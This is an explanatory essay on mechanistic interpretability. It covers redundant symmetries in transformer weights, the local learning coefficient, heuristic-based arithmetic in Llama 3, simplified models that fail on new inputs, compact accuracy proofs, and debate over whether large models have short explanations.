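File size overstates how much a network has learned, partly because many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Attention heads are an example. Let *M* be any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, and replace a head's query matrix *Q* with *QM* and its key matrix *K* with *K*(*M*⁻¹)ᵀ. The QK matrix stays the same:

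(*QM*)(*M*⁻¹*K*ᵀ) = *QK*ᵀ

An attention head's scores stay the same if its query weights and biases are multiplied by an invertible 64 × 64 matrix *M* and its key weights and biases by the inverse transpose of *M*. Small changes to *M* can go in 64² = 4,096 independent directions, and the value and output matrices allow another 4,096. Across 144 heads, the weights can therefore change in 1,179,648 independent directions without affecting the output, which is equal to 0.95% of the parameter count.

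The 9,216 key biases have no effect. Each adds the same amount to all of a token's attention scores in its head, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. The order of the MLP neurons is also arbitrary, but recording it for all 12 layers takes only about 47 kilobytes. These exact symmetries make the file about 1% larger than necessary.

We can leave out much more if we accept a slightly worse model. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, such as −0.75, −0.65 and so on up to 0.75. A weight of 0.3312 then becomes 0.35, and GPT-2 small shrinks to 62 megabytes.

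*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites pruning studies that suggest only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance. Fine-tuning seems to need even fewer numbers. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a 2021 study adapted a 335-million-parameter language model to a new task by adjusting just 200 numbers, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. That result measures the size of a change to a trained model, but its relation to the complexity of the model itself is unclear.

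A small average drop in performance can also hide a large drop on particular inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that pruning image classifiers did the most damage on a subset of images. People also tended to find these images harder to classify.

### The local learning coefficient

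The local learning coefficient measures effective complexity without relying on one compression method. It depends on how much the weights can vary before the loss gets worse. Take the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let *V*(ε) be their volume. As ε approaches zero,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and *m*, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. A network with a small λ leaves a large volume of good settings even at a strict tolerance, so its weights don't need to be precise.

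Three examples with two weights between −1 and 1 show how λ works:

| Loss above the minimum | Area for ε = 0.01 | Area for ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w₁*² + *w₂*² | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 1 |
| *w₁*² | 0.4 | 0.04 | ½ |
| (*w₁w₂*)² | 1.32 | 0.224 | ½ |

In the first row, both weights matter, and a tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the area by a factor of 100. In the second, *w₂* has no effect, and the area shrinks by a factor of only 10. In the third, both weights affect the loss, but when either is small, the other hardly matters. The multiplicity is 2, so the area shrinks even more slowly at first.

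If all *d* weights matter independently, λ is *d*/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. For GPT-2 small, *d*/2 is 62.2 million. The symmetries of the attention heads alone reduce the largest possible λ to 61.6 million, and the true value may be far lower.

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to description length. Suppose we want to send someone *n* examples by first sending a model and then using its predictions to encode the examples. More precise weights make the examples cheaper to encode but the model more expensive to send. Under some technical assumptions, including that some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly, there is a code that costs about

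λ ln *n* − (*m* − 1) ln ln *n*

nats more than encoding the examples with the true probabilities. When all the weights matter independently and *n* is a million, this comes to ½ ln 1,000,000 = 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits, per weight.

They then compared estimates of λ with actual compression in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, testing models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many stages of training. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. For quantisation, the relationship was linear over much of training. The agreement supports both measures, but nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the estimates can't be checked directly.

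Even an exact λ would measure only how much information the weights need to contain. A model that had memorised a list of unrelated facts could have the same λ as one that had learned a complicated algorithm, but only the algorithm could have an explanation much shorter than a list.

### Arithmetic without a single algorithm

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found no single procedure for subtraction, although "the model subtracts the second number from the first" is a natural explanation of the answer 158. The paper focused on Llama 3 8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as one token.

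The researchers first used activation patching to find a circuit made of whole components. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged an excellent 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but the circuit shows only where the model does the arithmetic, not how.

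Nikankin and colleagues therefore examined individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the performance. Many responded to simple patterns in the numbers, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

No single neuron identifies the answer, but several together can. Suppose one raises the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 120 to 160, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar when it combines the last digit of a sum with its rough size.

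Ablation supported this explanation. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the heuristic applied. The effect on other prompts was smaller. The researchers also removed, for each prompt, only neurons from the heuristics that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons.

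"It uses a bag of heuristics" is a better description than "it subtracts", but it still isn't enough to predict which arithmetic problems the model will get wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected errors where too few heuristics applied. Together, those neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less, and the size of that boost depends on the values of the weights.

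The categories also came from the researchers, who looked for patterns people can recognise. The results may not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time, since carrying digits would be easier for them.

### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs and still misrepresent it on others. Friedman and colleagues showed this with two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The first layer roughly computes each bracket's nesting depth, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

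Researchers reduced the queries and keys in the second layer of a transformer trained on bracket patterns to four dimensions, a common way to make attention easier to visualise. On patterns from the training data, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost every time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. The four dimensions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and to omit finer distinctions that new patterns require.

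Another simplification, in which Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the token with the highest score, had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

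The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time, and the worst case was a head that seems to be an induction head. When the next character continued a name from earlier in the function, simplifying this head to 16 dimensions left only 75% of predictions unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in languages the model hadn't seen. The models in these experiments were small, but simplifying a whole circuit could change its behaviour more than simplifying one head.

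### Compact proofs

Tests on new inputs can reveal that an explanation is wrong, but they can't cover every input. Gross and colleagues instead used explanations to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and still guarantees high accuracy.

The models have one attention head and no MLPs, and output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4. With one 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets only about 53% of the attention. The description "the head attends to the largest number and copies it" is therefore barely true for this input, and a proof has to show that smaller effects don't change the answer.

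Each proof is a calculation on the weights that gives an accuracy the model can't fall below. The table compares four of the 102 methods, averaged over the 151 models:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate pathways through and around the head | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
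| Also rough approximations of the scores and the direct pathway | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is a clear success for interpretability, because it cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. Making the proof 16 times shorter loses another 25 points.

The guarantees fall because a proof must allow for the worst case wherever it lacks an explanation. Suppose an approximation leaves ten errors, each between −0.1 and 0.1. In the real model they may almost cancel, but without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof must allow for a total error of 1. Gross and colleagues found an extreme case in the head's table of scores, which is almost exactly a rank-one matrix, with its largest component about 620 times as strong as the next. When they separately approximated each of the matrices that produce the table, the worst-case error was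 orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

Part of the shortfall in the 28.3% guarantee comes from the demand for certainty, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the explanation covers. Still, among proofs of similar length, models that fitted the rank-one description more closely had higher guarantees, so the method does give accurate explanations higher scores. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for this reason, as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. The method is much harder to apply to language models, which have MLPs and many layers, and for which the right answer is rarely so easy to define.

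### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation of a network can also pass every test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. These circuits had about 536 possible interpretations each, on average.

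One neuron can have several interpretations because researchers must decide which of its activations count as true. If a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its output is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if outputs above 0.5 count as true, and an AND gate if only outputs above 1.5 do.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, which suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from unused capacity.

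These numbers partly result from weak tests. A circuit passed if it worked alone, even if it behaved differently inside the full network. And if a description keeps all three values of the neuron above, there is no need to label the neuron as either OR or AND. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, but they also consider that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict and control behaviour.

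Later work found similar ambiguity in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that different circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The argument relies on counting subsets of connections, and 40 connections have about 1.1 trillion. If a subset's total effect on the answer lies between −10 and 10, rounding to the nearest thousandth leaves only about 20,000 possible totals, so a huge number of subsets must share a total. When the model's answer leads the alternatives by a clear margin, small differences between totals don't change it.

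*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured this in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first step's answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that a few neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce the change.

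Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had low confidence in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had high confidence. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

A separate experiment by Yavuz shows how a group of neurons can look more meaningful than it is. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

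Circuits with different parts can implement the same program. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method used to find the circuits seemed to pick one of many equivalent versions, depending on the inputs. If so, a description of the shared mechanism could be more accurate than any list of its parts.

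A model can also use several mechanisms for what we call a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task can overlap little and perform poorly on one another's examples. A single circuit found from all the examples might match the model well only because it combines the variants' circuits.

The right level of detail is also hard to choose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across five language models. Circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of the same task, but also across different tasks, because they mostly contained the same MLPs. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied too much between examples to describe the task in general.

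### Do large models have short explanations?

Researchers such as Turner and colleagues and the Goodfire team hope that networks will look much simpler once we find the right parts to describe. On this view, the difficulties so far come from treating neurons, heads or single weights as the units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, for example, suggests extending its one-at-a-time descriptions to frontier language models once researchers find better units for dense models.

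Some evidence supports this hope. In one tiny language model, a few percent of the virtual weights account for most of the benefit, and Goodfire's small model needs only about 2% of its pieces at any one position. But models made from such pieces still perform only as well as models trained with a small fraction of the original's pretraining compute.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott think the hope is probably misplaced. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that the weights of advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could do the same job.

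This is a strong argument that one paragraph can't completely explain a network. But file size exaggerates how much a short description leaves out. A useful explanation could also be too long for one person to remember, such as a moderately long program with a huge table of facts that people look up as needed. And an explanation of one answer can leave out the parts of the model that don't affect that answer.

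Their second argument, which is harder to answer, is that compression tends to lose rare cases, and those are often the ones that matter for safety. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models failed in this way on inputs unlike those used to build them. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found components involved in one task, but these explained the model's behaviour less well when the question format changed slightly.

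Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study pressure instead of individual molecules. They note that models often behave much the same after losing whole layers, and take this as a sign that we can learn little from single components. But similar behavior on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of similar behavior on unusual ones, so high-level descriptions should be tested on new inputs, just as circuits should.

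### When a short description is enough

A description is adequate for a question if everything it leaves out could change without changing the answer. Weather forecasts can ignore individual molecules because countless arrangements of molecules produce the same pressure and the same weather. For a neural network, the details we can ignore depend on what we want to know:

| Question | Sufficient description |
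|---|---|
| How many multiplications does one pass take? | Architecture and input length |
| Which mistakes did training penalise? | Training objective and data |
| How often is the model right on questions like those in a test? | Measured behaviour |
| Why does a bracket counter fail on long lists? | A circuit sketch that includes the averaging step |
| Can a rare input make the model do something harmful? | The full weights, or a simpler description proved to cover that input |

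"It predicts the next word" is a fair answer to the second question for GPT-2, but it doesn't answer the third, because models trained to predict the next word differ greatly in what they get right.

An explanation can be both short and useful. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket counter omits more than a thousand connections, but it correctly predicted two kinds of mistake. Before we trust such an account on another kind of input, we have to test it there or prove that the omitted connections can't affect the result.
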